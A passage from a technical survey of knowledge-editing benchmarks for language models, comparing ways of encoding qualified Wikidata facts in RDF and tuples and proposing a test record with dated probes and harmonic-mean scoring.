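| SCR | Full text | 43.64 | 53.04 |

AlphaEdit changes a model's weights in a way meant to protect existing knowledge. SCR, the baseline from He and colleagues, stores the text outside the model and retrieves what seems relevant to each question. He and colleagues conclude that weight editing struggles to capture the relations within an event. But the weight-editing methods received split triples while the others received the full text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the format. AKEW's results suggest that the format matters, since IKE's accuracy on WikiUpdate fell from 76.10 per cent with passages to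 29.43 per cent with extracted triples.

The format probably doesn't explain ROME's fall to zero, because ROME also collapsed after a long series of simple zsRE edits. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern on events. Most weight-editing methods did poorly on single events and almost completely broke down on sequences, while SCR had the best results in nearly all settings. They trace the collapse to directions in which the model's internal signal hardly varies. The relative size of a change in direction k is

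R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

where c_k is the change and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the signal across n inputs. If σ_k is tiny, even a small change swamps the signal. This could happen with any kind of edit, whether or not the triples are properly linked.

### Finding the qualifier that went wrong

A passage can include any qualifier, even one for which Wikidata has no property. It also suits editing methods that work through the prompt, which currently do better on events. But it tests a qualifier only if the questions ask about it. A model that learned the wrong start date for Sunak would still pass WikiUpdate's undated question. ELKEN's questions come from a list of relations, so a failure can be traced to a relation, but a template without a date can't reveal an error in the date.

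EvEdit comes closest, because some of its questions ask for a date or depend on one. But it doesn't record which detail each question tests, and it averages the scores over all of them. In one printed example, the model with the event in its prompt was asked when Yasuda discovered her passion for the piano, and it replied that she had played the violin until 2023. This reply is true but doesn't answer the question, yet Liu and colleagues label it successful.

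Suppose an edited model outputs "violin" when asked for Yasuda's main instrument in 2025. It may have learned about the piano but confused the dates, or it may have learned nothing from the event. To tell these apart, a tester needs several questions that differ in one detail, and a record of which detail that is. With free text, someone first has to find the details and work out which belong together, and ChatGPT dropped "since 2022" when doing this. A Wikidata statement already lists the details separately and attaches them to the right triple. It would therefore be better to write the passage from the full statement, give the passage to the editing method, and keep the statement for marking the answers.

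## Ways to write a qualified fact in a knowledge graph

To mark answers against full statements, a benchmark builder first has to store them, and some formats lose track of which date belongs to which period. Donald Trump is a hard case. He became the US head of government in 2017, left office in 2021 and returned in 2025, so two statements share one main triple:

- (United States, head of government, Donald Trump)[start time: 20 January 2017, end time: 20 January 2021]
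- (United States, head of government, Donald Trump)[start time: 20 January 2025]

*Reifying RDF* (Hernández, Hogan and Krötzsch, 2015) uses Grover Cleveland, the only US president before Donald Trump to serve two non-consecutive terms, to explain why a Wikidata statement needs an identifier. Wikidata records his terms as two statements with the same main triple but different dates, predecessors and successors.

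They also set two criteria for judging formats. Different states of Wikidata should produce different RDF graphs, because otherwise the format loses information. Every query on the original data should also have a translation that returns the same answers.

### Four encodings with an identifier

Hernández and colleagues compare four encodings. All of them give the statement an identifier, here `term1`, and attach the dates to it in the same way:

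```
term1   start time   2017-01-20
term1   end time     2021-01-20
```

They differ in how they connect `term1` to the main triple. Standard reification, the oldest method, lists the parts one by one:

```
term1   subject     United States
term1   predicate   head of government
term1   object      Donald Trump
```

With the dates, the first term takes five triples and the second takes four because it has no end date, for a total of nine. Everything about a term is easy to find from its identifier. But no triple connects the United States directly to Trump, so a simple search for the country's head of government finds nothing.

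Wikidata's own method is an n-ary relation, with a statement node like the one between Messi and Argentina:

```
United States   head of government (statement)   term1
term1           head of government (value)       Donald Trump
```

This takes four triples for the first term and seven for both. Two more triples, needed only once per property, link the two special versions of "head of government" to the ordinary one. Using the ordinary property for the first link would take fewer triples, but that link would mean that the head of government of the United States is a statement identifier.

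A third option is to invent a new property for each statement, known as a singleton property:

```
United States   term1                   Donald Trump
term1           singleton property of   head of government
```

The count is again four and seven. The country and the president now have a direct link, but the graph needs a separate property for every statement, which many databases handle badly.

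Named graphs add a fourth field to the triple:

```
United States   head of government   Donald Trump   term1
```

The first term takes three rows, and the two terms together take five. A program that ignores the fourth field can read the main triple as usual. But people also use graph names for other purposes, such as recording where a batch of data came from. Champin and Lindström (2026) point out in *RDF 1.2 Primer* that RDF has no standard way to indicate which purpose a name serves. Someone who mistook `term1` and `term2` for sources might conclude that two sources confirm a single presidency.

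All four encodings keep Trump's periods apart because each period has its own identifier. These counts treat a date as a single value. Wikidata can also describe each date with its day, precision and calendar, which would add nine triples for Trump's three dates in every encoding.

### RDF-star and RDF 1.2

RDF-star is an extension of RDF that attaches details to the triple itself, without an identifier. In the notation of Hartig, Champin and colleagues (2021), in *RDF-star and SPARQL-star*, double angle brackets mark a quoted triple:

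```
United States   head of government   Donald Trump
<< United States   head of government   Donald Trump >>   start time   2017-01-20
<< United States   head of government   Donald Trump >>   end time     2021-01-20
```

That makes three triples for the first term. The first line asserts the main triple. Leaving it out would keep the description of the claim without stating that the claim is true, which is useful for a hypothesis, such as that Constantine of Preslav created the Cyrillic script.

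The second term adds one line, which attaches the start date 2025-01-20 to the same quoted triple. Hartig and colleagues state that a quoted triple denotes the same thing wherever it appears. The four triples therefore describe a single presidency with two start dates and one end date. A single Wikidata statement with those three dates would produce the same triples, so plain RDF-star fails the standard that Hernández and colleagues set.

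A person could still sort out the dates, since a term that began in 2025 can't have ended in 2021, but software might get them wrong. A common way to find the current officeholder is to look for a statement with no end time, and this would miss Trump because the merged record has one. If his second term ends in 2029, the record will then have two start dates and two end dates. A program that pairs every start with every later end would find three terms, including one from 2017 to 2029 that covers Joe Biden's entire presidency.

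Qualifiers other than dates have no natural order that would help match them to the right statement. If the merged record of Trump's two terms included predecessors and successors, it would list Barack Obama and Biden as his predecessors and Biden as his successor, without showing which belongs to which term. A merged record of George C. Scott's two marriages would contain only one "end cause: divorce" triple, because an RDF graph is a set and has no duplicates.

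Hartig and colleagues remedy this by adding a node for each occurrence of the triple. `term1` and `term2` each link to the quoted triple and have their own dates. Including the main triple, the first term takes four triples and the two terms together take six.

RDF 1.2, the next version of the RDF standard, builds in a similar arrangement. Kellogg, Hartig and colleagues (2026), in *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, call the embedded triple a triple term, and the node that refers to it a reifier:

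```
United States   head of government   Donald Trump
term1   reifies      <<( United States   head of government   Donald Trump )>>
term1   start time   2017-01-20
term1   end time     2021-01-20
term2   reifies      <<( United States   head of government   Donald Trump )>>
term2   start time   2025-01-20
```

The specification allows several distinct reifiers for the same proposition, so each period in which it held can have its own reifier. It also lets one reifier refer to several propositions, and a reifier can stand for a statement, a belief or an event. A benchmark builder would need a stricter rule of one reifier per statement and one main triple per reifier.

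Apache Jena's *Support of RDF-star (Community Group)*, the documentation for a widely used RDF program, warns that double angle brackets without parentheses mean something different in RDF 1.2 than in RDF-star. They are now shorthand for a reifying triple, and each use creates a new reifier unless the file names one. Read as RDF 1.2, the RDF-star lines above would therefore put Trump's first start date on one node and his first end date on another, instead of merging his two terms into one.

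RDF 1.2 is behind schedule: W3C, which sets web standards, planned to complete it in the third quarter of 2025 (*RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter*, 2025). Three programs (Jena, Oxigraph and Comunica) had implemented the drafts by January 2026, according to the minutes of W3C's *RDF-star WG meeting* (2026). In April, the working group's co-chair, Lassila (2026), announced that the data model and its semantics had become Candidate Recommendations, the stage at which W3C gathers experience from implementers. The data model was still at that stage in August. A draft guide for existing users came out on 14 July, according to CADE Project's *W3C publishes draft guide to changes in RDF 1.2* (2026).

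### Tuples and qualifier sets

Machine-learning researchers often write facts as tuples instead of RDF. In a flat n-ary tuple, one relation name covers all the values:

```
head_of_government_start_end(United States, Donald Trump, 2017-01-20, 2021-01-20)
head_of_government_start(United States, Donald Trump, 2025-01-20)
```

Counting the relation name, these have five and four fields. The periods stay separate, but they are stored under two different relations, so a search for all heads of government has to include both. With k optional qualifiers, one property could need up to 2^k relation names, or 1,024 for ten qualifiers.

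In *Message Passing for Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs*, Galkin, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) raise this objection and add that a flat tuple doesn't show which values form the main triple. An earlier model, NaLP, kept a label for every value, but it split a fact with k qualifiers into k + 2 equal label-value pairs, so "Donald Trump" had the same status as "20 January 2017".

Their preferred form is the hyper-relational fact, which keeps the main triple separate from a set of qualifier pairs:

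```
(United States, head of government, Donald Trump,
    {(start time, 2017-01-20), (end time, 2021-01-20)})
(United States, head of government, Donald Trump,
    {(start time, 2025-01-20)})
```

These have seven and five fields. A program can easily search by the main triple alone or with any of the qualifiers. The two facts differ only in their qualifiers, so they would be identical without the dates. Galkin and colleagues define a graph as a list of facts, which could hold both copies. *Query Embedding on Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs* (Alivanistos, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set, which would hold only one.

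Splitting a hyper-relational fact into quintuples, each with the main triple and one qualifier pair, has the same problem as RDF-star. Trump's two terms as president would become three quintuples, two with start dates and one with an end date, and nothing would show which start date goes with the end date.

| Encoding | First term | Both terms | Trump's two periods | Easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
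| Direct triple | 1 triple | 1 triple | Merged, with no dates | A subject's objects |
| Standard reification | 5 triples | 9 triples | Apart | All details of a known statement |
| Statement node | 4 triples, plus 2 per property | 7 triples, plus 2 per property | Apart | All of a subject's statements |
| Singleton property | 4 triples | 7 triples | Apart | Links between two known entities |
| Named graph | 3 rows | 5 rows | Apart | Main triples, with or without details |
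| RDF-star, quoted triple only | 3 triples | 4 triples | Merged | Details of a triple that occurs once |
| RDF-star with occurrence nodes | 4 triples | 6 triples | Apart | Main triples and single occurrences |
| RDF 1.2 | 4 triples | 6 triples | Apart | Main triples and single statements |
| Quintuples | 10 fields | 15 fields | Merged | Facts with a given qualifier |
| Flat tuple | 5 fields | 9 fields | Apart, under two relations | Facts with the same kinds of qualifier |
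| Hyper-relational fact | 7 fields | 12 fields | Apart if the qualifiers differ | Main triples, with any choice of qualifiers |

### Size and speed on Wikidata

Hernández and colleagues tested the four encodings with identifiers on an export of Wikidata from February 2015. The export had 57,088,184 statements that could take qualifiers, using 1,311 different properties. They ran 14 queries with each encoding on each of five databases and stopped any query that took longer than a minute.

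| Encoding | Triples to link identifiers and main triples | Number in 2015 | Fastest, out of 70 | Answered, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reification | 3n | 171.3 million | 16 | 44 |
| Statement node | 2(n + m) | 114.2 million | 16 | 49 |
| Singleton property | 2n | 114.2 million | 4 | 20 |
| Named graph | n (with a fourth field) | 57.1 million | 17 | 47 |

The full dataset is only about 39 per cent larger with standard reification than with named graphs. The part that varies between encodings is three times as large, but another 237.6 million triples, including the qualifiers, are the same in every encoding. In tests on smaller samples, the index files on disk were often almost the same size, probably because the databases compressed the repetition.

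The choice of database mattered more than the choice among the three leading encodings. Virtuoso was the most reliable with all four encodings. Singleton properties performed badly because most of the databases weren't designed for millions of properties. One of them, 4store, created two new files for each property. It was also slow to load named graphs, and the team stopped loading the full set when the speed fell to 24 triples a second.

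The columns for standard reification and statement nodes were swapped in the first published version of these results. Hernández and colleagues later corrected the error, and the table above uses the corrected figures.

Two of the queries were about cities with female mayors. To find every city, a program has to follow "subclass of" links for any number of steps, so that it includes cities with a more specific type, such as "capital city". SPARQL allows this search only when the facts are written with statement nodes or named graphs.

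These databases are more than a decade old, and the comparison does not include RDF 1.2. Speed would hardly matter for an editing benchmark, since a few thousand facts fit easily into any database.

### What qualifiers add to predictions

A different kind of evidence comes from link prediction, in which a program guesses a missing part of a fact. Given the United States, "head of government" and perhaps some qualifiers, it ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank:

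MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rank

A program that always puts the right answer first scores 1, and one that always puts it second scores 0.5.

Galkin and colleagues built StarE, a neural network that represents each entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers. It combines the vectors for each qualifier pair, such as "academic degree" and "doctorate", and adds up the results for all the pairs in a fact. After a further learned transformation, this gives a single qualifier vector h_q. One way to combine it with the vector h_r for the main relation is

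α h_r + (1 − α) h_q

where α sets how much weight the main relation gets. "Educated at" with a doctorate then has a different vector from "educated at" with a teaching diploma. The network uses these vectors to pass information between connected entities, and a second network ranks the answers.

The standard datasets at the time were WikiPeople and JF17K, and Galkin and colleagues found that neither tested qualifiers well. About 13 per cent of the statements in WikiPeople contain a literal (a date, a number or a piece of text). Link-prediction methods conventionally drop literals, and only 2.6 per cent of the remaining statements have any qualifiers, so a program could ignore qualifiers completely with almost no effect on its score.

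In JF17K, about 44.5 per cent of the test statements had the same main triple as a training statement. If Trump's first term were in the training data and his second in the test data, a program could answer correctly from memory without using the qualifiers. Removing this overlap reduced StarE's score from 0.574 to 0.376, and the score of a simpler network that used only triples from 0.534 to 0.334. The overlap had therefore inflated both scores by about the same amount.

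Their replacement, WD50K, comes from a Wikidata export of August 2019:

1. They started with entities from an older link-prediction dataset and took their Wikidata statements.
2. They kept only main objects and qualifier values that are Wikidata items, which removed all dates, numbers and text.
3. They dropped entities mentioned only once.
4. They split the statements at random, then removed any training or validation statement that shared its main triple with a test statement.

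This left 236,507 statements about 47,156 entities, and 13.6 per cent of the statements have at least one qualifier. Three smaller versions have a higher proportion of statements with qualifiers. The table compares StarE's scores with and without qualifiers, using the same pair of networks each time.

| Dataset | Statements with qualifiers | MRR, triples only | MRR, with qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
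| WikiPeople | 2.6% | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| JF17K | 45.9% | 0.562 | 0.574 |
| WD50K | 13.6% | 0.308 | 0.349 |
| WD50K (33) | 31.2% | 0.246 | 0.331 |
| WD50K (66) | 64.5% | 0.297 | 0.481 |
| WD50K (100) | 100% | 0.380 | 0.654 |

On WD50K, the gain from qualifiers grows with the share of qualified statements and reaches 0.274 when every statement has one. (The largest gain given in the abstract is 25 points, or 0.25.) When every statement had a qualifier, StarE ranked the right answer first 58.8 per cent of the time using qualifiers and 27.6 per cent without them. Two qualifiers per statement gave nearly all of the gain.

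The scores don't show why the qualifiers helped. Some qualifiers narrow a fact down, as an academic degree does when the question is which university Einstein attended. Others nearly reveal the answer. If a question about the US head of government includes "replaced by: Joe Biden", a program only has to identify Biden's predecessor.

WD50K also can't test whether a program distinguishes Trump's two terms by their dates, because it has no dates. Predecessors and successors are items, so they could still separate the terms. But if one term were in the test set, step 4 would remove the other from the training data. This is sensible for link prediction, but it prevents testing whether a program that has learned one term can also learn the other.

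### Questions over a reified graph

StarE works on hyper-relational facts, but databases often store these as ordinary triples. Alivanistos and colleagues examined whether the storage format affects a neural network. They built StarQE, which adapts StarE to questions with several steps, such as:

Which university gave a bachelor's degree to the person who discovered the law of the photoelectric effect?

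One example question requires finding Einstein first and then his university, with the degree as a qualifier on the second step. Such questions, drawn from WD50K, follow seven patterns, and each comes in two forms, hyper-relational and reified.

Reification makes a question's graph larger and the path to its answer longer. A two-step question has three nodes (the starting point, an unknown person and the answer) and two links. If each link has one qualifier, standard reification adds six nodes, one for each statement, relation and qualifier value. The graph then has nine nodes and eight links, and the path from the starting point to the answer grows from two links to four.

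The logical meaning stays the same, and Alivanistos and colleagues report that StarQE was robust to the change. This suggests that a network trained on either form can learn to use the qualifiers, as long as the form keeps each one attached to the right statement. They didn't test a format that merges statements and leaves out the information needed to separate them.

### From graph networks to edited language models

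These experiments support one premise of the case for restoring qualifiers, that the main triple alone omits information that helps determine the answer. The overlap in JF17K is also a warning for knowledge-editing benchmarks. If an edit adds Trump's second term to a language model and the answer to the test question is "Donald Trump", a model that contains only the first term might pass. AToKe's extending edits have the same weakness.

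The experiments don't show that adding qualifiers to an edit request would make the edit work better. StarE trains from scratch on a graph and ranks a fixed list of entities, and each question includes the qualifiers. An editing method, by contrast, has to make a lasting change to a model already trained on text. In AToKe, ROME erased most earlier facts even when the edits included dates.

They also do not show which encoding a language model would handle best. A model normally receives a sentence, such as "Donald Trump became head of government of the United States on 20 January 2025", which does not indicate whether the benchmark's builder stored the fact as five triples or one tuple. The encoding matters earlier, when the builder writes the sentences and works out the right answers. If the encoding has merged Trump's terms in office, the questions or the answers will be wrong whichever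 model is tested.

### Identity, repeated qualifiers and open dates

For an editing benchmark, each statement needs an identifier that doesn't depend on its content. If the record of Trump's first term gives the wrong end date, a correction can then specify `term1` and replace that one value. Otherwise, the correction has to describe the statement by its main triple and its current dates, including the wrong one, and this description stops matching as soon as somebody changes any of them.

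Most of the encodings already have such an identifier. The hyper-relational form doesn't, but adding one is easy. StarE's software numbers the facts and uses the numbers to link a table of main triples to a table of qualifiers. Hernández and colleagues recommend a similar layout for Wikidata, with one table for main triples and their identifiers and another for the details. Wikidata assigns every statement an identifier, so a benchmark builder can copy it.

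The format also has to allow several values for one qualifier. Peter Sellers plays three characters in *Dr. Strangelove*, so his "cast member" statement needs "character role" three times. A set of qualifier pairs can hold all three roles, but a flat tuple with one slot for the role can hold only one, as can a data file that allows each qualifier name only once per record.

Sellers's roles all belong to one statement, but Trump's two start dates belong to two separate statements. Plain RDF-star would represent both cases as repeated qualifiers on a single quoted triple. Repeated qualifiers are therefore unambiguous only when statements also have identifiers.

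Trump's second term has no end date, so the format must allow that qualifier to be omitted. RDF and qualifier sets do, but queries must also handle a missing end date. One of the 14 test queries in the 2015 comparison lists US presidents with their terms and requires both a start and an end date, so it would return Trump's first term but not his second.

A missing end date can also mean that the end is unknown or that nobody has recorded it. Wikidata has special values for "unknown" and "none", but contributors often leave the qualifier out. Treating a missing end as infinity, as WikiFactDiff does, is harmless for dates in the past, but it would make Trump the right answer for 2035. Kellogg and colleagues describe an RDF graph as a static snapshot. A benchmark needs to store the date of that snapshot, because an open-ended fact doesn't establish the answer for any later day.

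## A test record that keeps the qualifiers

A store with statement identifiers, repeatable qualifiers and a snapshot date has most of what a test of qualifiers needs. As of December 2026, however, no published benchmark appears to edit hyper-relational facts in a language model and then test the model on their qualifiers. The closest work is a benchmark with dates precise to the day and a method for editing facts with several participants.

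### The nearest method and the nearest benchmark

Chan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperPatch*, store facts outside the language model in a hypergraph, where one link can join any number of things. They write a fact as

f = (r, {v1, ..., vn})

where r is the relation and the v's are the participants. Their argument is that splitting an event into triples lets a search pick up pieces of different events and combine them. The set has no labels for its members, though. With the relation "succeeded" and the set {Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham}, only the sentence stored with the link would show who succeeded whom.

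When an edit arrives, HyperPatch finds the most similar stored sentences and compares their phrases with those of the new one:

- If exactly one phrase differs, and it comes in the second half of the sentence, HyperPatch deletes the old fact and stores the new one.
- If the subject differs, or two phrases do, it keeps both facts.
- If the difference is larger, it ignores the edit.

Adding "The head of government of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham" would therefore delete the sentence about Starmer. If both sentences opened with a date, such as "Since 20 July 2026", they would differ in two phrases and both would stay.

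Chan and colleagues tested HyperPatch only on MQuAKE, whose facts are triples without dates. In the example they print, a football club switches to basketball, and every link in the hypergraph joins only two things. Using GPT-4o-mini, with all the real-world edits of MQuAKE-T in the store, HyperPatch got every step right in 93.63 per cent of questions, compared with 81.26 per cent for KeDKG, the best competitor.

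A version of HyperPatch that stored triples scored only 10.97 per cent, which Chan and colleagues take as evidence that triples break events apart. But KeDKG also stores triples, so the low score probably has more to do with how the HyperPatch version matched new facts to old ones than with triples themselves. None of the questions involves a qualifier, so the results can't show whether a hypergraph helps with qualifiers.

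Other recent datasets each have part of what is missing. *SetKE* (2025) introduces EditSet, which covers 710 Wikidata relations and collects cases where one subject has several objects, but stores them as triples, without qualifiers. *Temporal Fact Reasoning over Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs* (2023) combines qualifiers with explicit dates, but its data is meant for programs that reason over a graph.

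TimeConflict, from Huang and colleagues, is closer to a usable test. They paired each object that started after 1 January 2023 with its most recent predecessor. One record changes Toronto's mayor from John Tory, who left on 15 February 2023, to Olivia Chow, who started on 12 July. Neither was mayor for the 147 days in between, and a record with only one date for the change would not show this gap. However, the main experiments use questions about years, and a question about who was Toronto's mayor in 2023 would have two right answers.

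TimeConflict also treats every change as a succession, in which the new value replaces the old one. This works for mayors, but its 24 relations include "award received", with 1,519 records, and "educated at", with 165. Somebody who wins a second award has still won the first. A record therefore needs to include the kind of change it describes.

### A record for the British premiership

The record below is an invented example. It isn't in any dataset and nobody has run a model on it, but its facts about prime ministers are real.

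```
subject     United Kingdom
property    head of government
operation   succeed
snapshots   19 July 2026 and 5 December 2026

before
  term4   Keir Starmer    [start time: 5 July 2024]

after
  term4   Keir Starmer    [start time: 5 July 2024,
                           end time: 20 July 2026]
  term5   Andy Burnham    [start time: 20 July 2026]

unchanged
  term1   Boris Johnson   [start time: 24 July 2019,
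                           end time: 6 September 2022]
  term2   Liz Truss       [start time: 6 September 2022,
                           end time: 25 October 2022]
  term3   Rishi Sunak     [start time: 25 October 2022,
                           end time: 5 July 2024]

edit text   Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as head of
            government of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026.
```

The names `term1` to `term5` stand in for Wikidata's own statement identifiers. Any of the encodings that keep Trump's two terms separate could hold the same information. The record includes the unchanged statements so that it also contains the correct answer to a question about 2022, which is neither Starmer nor Burnham.

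The operation can take five values:

| Operation | Old statement | New statement | Right answer for a date before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contributors deprecate it | Takes over the period of the old one | New object |
| Succeed | Gains an end time | Starts when the new object does | Old object |
| Add | Stays as it was | Starts when the new object does | Old object |
| End | Gains an end time | None | Old object |
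| Change a qualifier | Keeps its main triple and identifier | None | Depends on the qualifier |

A program could work out most of these by comparing the statements before and after, but the label is useful when the data are incomplete. If nobody had entered Starmer's end time, the statements would look like an addition, and the builder could see from the conflict with "succeed" that a date is missing.

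Ten probes test the edit:

| Group | Probe | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifier | The head of government of the United Kingdom is | Andy Burnham |
| No qualifier | Who leads the British government? | Andy Burnham |
| Current | Who was the UK's head of government on 1 September 2026? | Andy Burnham |
| Current | On 1 December 2026, the British prime minister was | Andy Burnham |
| Past | Who was the UK's head of government in May 2025? | Keir Starmer |
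| Past | On 1 October 2022, the British prime minister was | Liz Truss |
| Past | Who was British prime minister immediately before Andy Burnham? | Keir Starmer |
| Other statements | The capital of the United Kingdom is | London |
| Other statements | What is the currency of the United Kingdom? | Pound sterling |
| Other statements | Who was the British head of state in 2023? | Charles III |

None of the dates falls on a handover day, when two names would be correct. The past group has questions about both a fixed time and the previous holder, following AToKe.

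Undated and dated questions about the present are in separate groups because a model can pass one and fail the other. Huang and colleagues edited GPT-J with AlphaEdit, entering the old and new facts as two dated edits. The model then correctly answered 96.8 per cent of dated questions about the present and 98.1 per cent of those about the past, but it gave the current answer to only 48.0 per cent of undated questions.

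Each group also needs more than one wording. GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the model and retrieves one when a question matches it, scored above 95 per cent on TimeConflict's dated questions with Llama 3. On paraphrases, it scored 7.5 per cent for questions about the present and 13.9 per cent for questions about the past, the same as the unedited model.

The last group covers damage that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts miss because those prompts are about other subjects. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) warns that editing several facts about one subject can disturb related facts about that subject. The head-of-state question is the hardest of the three because it involves the same country and a similar office.

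### A record for Einstein's degrees

The British record has no probes for a role or a place because its statements have no such qualifiers. Einstein's education can fill that group. Suppose a database lists his Zurich diploma as a bachelor's degree:

```
subject     Albert Einstein
property    educated at
operation   change a qualifier

before
  edu1   ETH Zurich              [start time: 1896, end time: 1900,
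                                  academic degree: bachelor's degree]
after
  edu1   ETH Zurich              [start time: 1896, end time: 1900,
                                  academic degree: teaching diploma]
unchanged
  edu2   University of Zurich    [academic degree: doctorate]
```

This is one of the edits that CounterFact's format can't express. The probes could be:

- **No qualifier:** At which universities did Einstein study? (ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich)
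- **Past:** Where was Einstein studying in 1898? (ETH Zurich)
- **Role or place:** Which qualification did Einstein gain from ETH Zurich? (a teaching diploma)
- **Role or place:** Which university awarded Einstein's doctorate? (the University of Zurich)
- **Other statements:** Where was Einstein born? (Ulm)

There is no current group because Einstein is no longer studying anywhere. The qualifier is the answer to the first degree question, while in the second it is a condition that narrows two universities to one. An editing method that only made "teaching diploma" more likely after Einstein's name could pass the first question and damage the model's answer to the second.

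### Scoring two editors

Suppose two invented editing methods, A and B, each change Starmer to Burnham. The "present" group below combines the undated and current probes.

| | Present | Past | Other statements | Present-tense success | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 4/4 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Editor B | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A benchmark with only present-tense questions would rank A first. The harmonic mean of three group scores x1, x2 and x3 is

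H = 3 / (1/x1 + 1/x2 + 1/x3)

For B, the mean is 3 / (4/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. For A, one term is 1/0, so the mean is 0 by convention, which is also its limit as the past score approaches 0.

B would also win on an ordinary average, by 0.92 to 0.67. The harmonic mean makes more difference when the ordinary averages are closer. An editor that scored 1, 0.1 and 1 would have the same ordinary average as one that scored 0.7 in every group, but its harmonic mean would be 0.25 instead of 0.7. H can never exceed three times the lowest score, so perfect answers about the present can't make up for losing facts about the past. Meng and colleagues already combine CounterFact's three main scores in this way.

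With only three past questions in a record, a score of zero can easily be bad luck. It would be safer to average each group over all the records first, then take the harmonic mean of those averages. The separate scores should also appear next to the combined one, because someone whose service only answers questions about today might reasonably prefer A.

The contrast isn't far-fetched. On GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues report these scores for TimeConflict's real changes, in per cent:

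| Method | Dated questions about the present | Dated questions about the past | Harmonic mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 90.0 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| PRISM Edit | 71.6 | 63.1 | 67.1 |

AlphaEdit clearly leads on questions about the present but falls far behind on the combined score. Whether this reflects a loss of historical knowledge depends on what the model could answer before the edit.

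### Facts the model never knew

The unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 1.9 per cent of the questions about the past correctly. AlphaEdit raised this to 7.4 per cent and PRISM Edit to 63.1 per cent, so almost all of PRISM Edit's correct answers came from facts that the edit taught the model. Both methods received the old answer along with the new one. The comparison therefore shows how well each method can store two dated answers together, but very little about whether an edit preserves what a model already knows.

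The remedy is to ask every probe before the edit as well as after it, and to report two scores. The first is retention:

retention = (probes answered correctly both before and after) / (probes answered correctly before)

The second score is accuracy on old facts that the edit supplied and that the model couldn't recall before the edit. If Editor A's model had no prior information about Truss, its wrong answer about October 2022 would count towards neither score, because the edit text doesn't mention her.

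Measuring retention requires enough facts that the model already knows. In a sample of 1,000 records, 1.9 per cent is 19 records, and the 15.7 per cent that Llama 3 answered is 157. Larger and newer models should know many more, but they can also already know many of the "new" facts, as *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* found in MQuAKE-T. A model trained on text from autumn 2026 would probably name Burnham without any edit, so the present group also needs a check for what the model knows before editing.

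Invented changes avoid that problem, but they need invented dates. Huang and colleagues gave dates to 6,219 CounterFact records. In one, William Hardy Wilson is an architect "prior to 2027" and a journalist from then on, although he died in 1955. Rejecting that edit would be reasonable, so a builder who wants the past group to be fair should at least check that the subject is alive.

### Missing and wrong qualifiers

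A record can be no more reliable than the dates in Wikidata. When an end date is missing, it is safer to leave it out than to fill in the successor's start date, even for a relation with one value at a time. In Toronto, filling it in would have kept Tory in office for 147 extra days. It is also safer to ask only about times that the recorded dates clearly cover, such as the day after a known start.

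An automatic check for overlapping periods can find impossible dates, but not wrong dates that fit together. If Wikidata had Starmer leaving and Burnham arriving on 20 June 2026, a month early, the record would pass. When Huang and colleagues audited TimeConflict, the old and new periods didn't overlap in 99.96 per cent of records. The figure was lower in some small relations, but never below 89.8 per cent. They also inspected 1,000 records by hand.

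Wikidata's edit history could help separate corrections from real changes. *WiDiff* (2026) describes a way to extract these edits, which a builder could use to collect statements from before and after each edit. But the history records when the contributor made the edit, not when the event happened. Somebody might enter a 2022 resignation in 2026. For a few hundred records, a person could check each date against the contributor's reference, as the government's own page allows for Burnham.

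### Putting qualifiers into words

Wikidata statements are not written as sentences, and qualifiers make them harder to put into words. *WDV* (Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl, 2022) measured how well software can word even the simplest Wikidata facts. T5, a language model, wrote a sentence for each of 7,607 main triples covering 439 properties. Crowd workers then rated 1,426 of the sentences, with at least five people on each task.

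More than 96 per cent of the sentences had a median fluency of at least 3 out of 5, and most workers agreed that almost 93 per cent had the same meaning as the triple. Some were fluent but wrong. T5 wrote "Decius is a child of Hostilian" from a triple giving Hostilian as the child of the Roman emperor Decius. The sentence scored 4 for fluency, but only two in five workers accepted its meaning. Workers also mistakenly gave low marks to "Eve Towards the Light is 268 centimetres high", apparently without realising that it is about a painting.

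None of these triples had qualifiers, though Amaral and colleagues note that the properties "inception" and "different from" need them to make complete sense. They suggest also giving the model the qualifiers, but didn't test this.

Sentences that already contain qualifiers are easier to find than to generate. Chia (2022), in *A Dataset for Hyper-Relational Extraction and a Cube-Filling Approach*, built HyperRED by matching the openings of Wikipedia articles with qualified Wikidata statements. A sentence counted as a match if it mentioned the subject, the object and the value of a qualifier. HyperRED has 44,372 facts, with 62 relations and 44 kinds of qualifier:

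| Type of qualifier | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 48% | (Tennyson, member of, ASCAP)[start time: 1950] |
| Quantity | 19% | (Szewczyk, member of sports team, Poland)[number of matches played: 37] |
| Role | 12% | (John Sculley, employer, Apple)[position held: CEO] |
| Part and whole | 11% | (Ohio, legislative body, Ohio General Assembly)[has part: Ohio Senate] |
| Location | 9% | (Donner, candidacy in election, 1931 election)[electoral district: Islington West] |

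The roles and locations could supply probes that no editing benchmark has, such as "Which district did Donner contest in 1931?" One example, like Einstein's record, concerns a degree, Leonard Parker's PhD from Harvard, with 1967 as the end time. However, each HyperRED fact has only one qualifier, so a benchmark builder would have to go back to Wikidata to find out which qualifiers belong to the same statement.

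Two annotators checked each match in 6,780 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 76 per cent of the matches correct. Their agreement, as Cohen's kappa, was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors involved dates. For example, the sentence "Robin Johns left Northamptonshire at the end of the 1971 season" had matched a fact with 1971 as the start time. In an editing benchmark, that mistake would record the end of a player's time at a club as its start, and every past and current probe would have the wrong answer.

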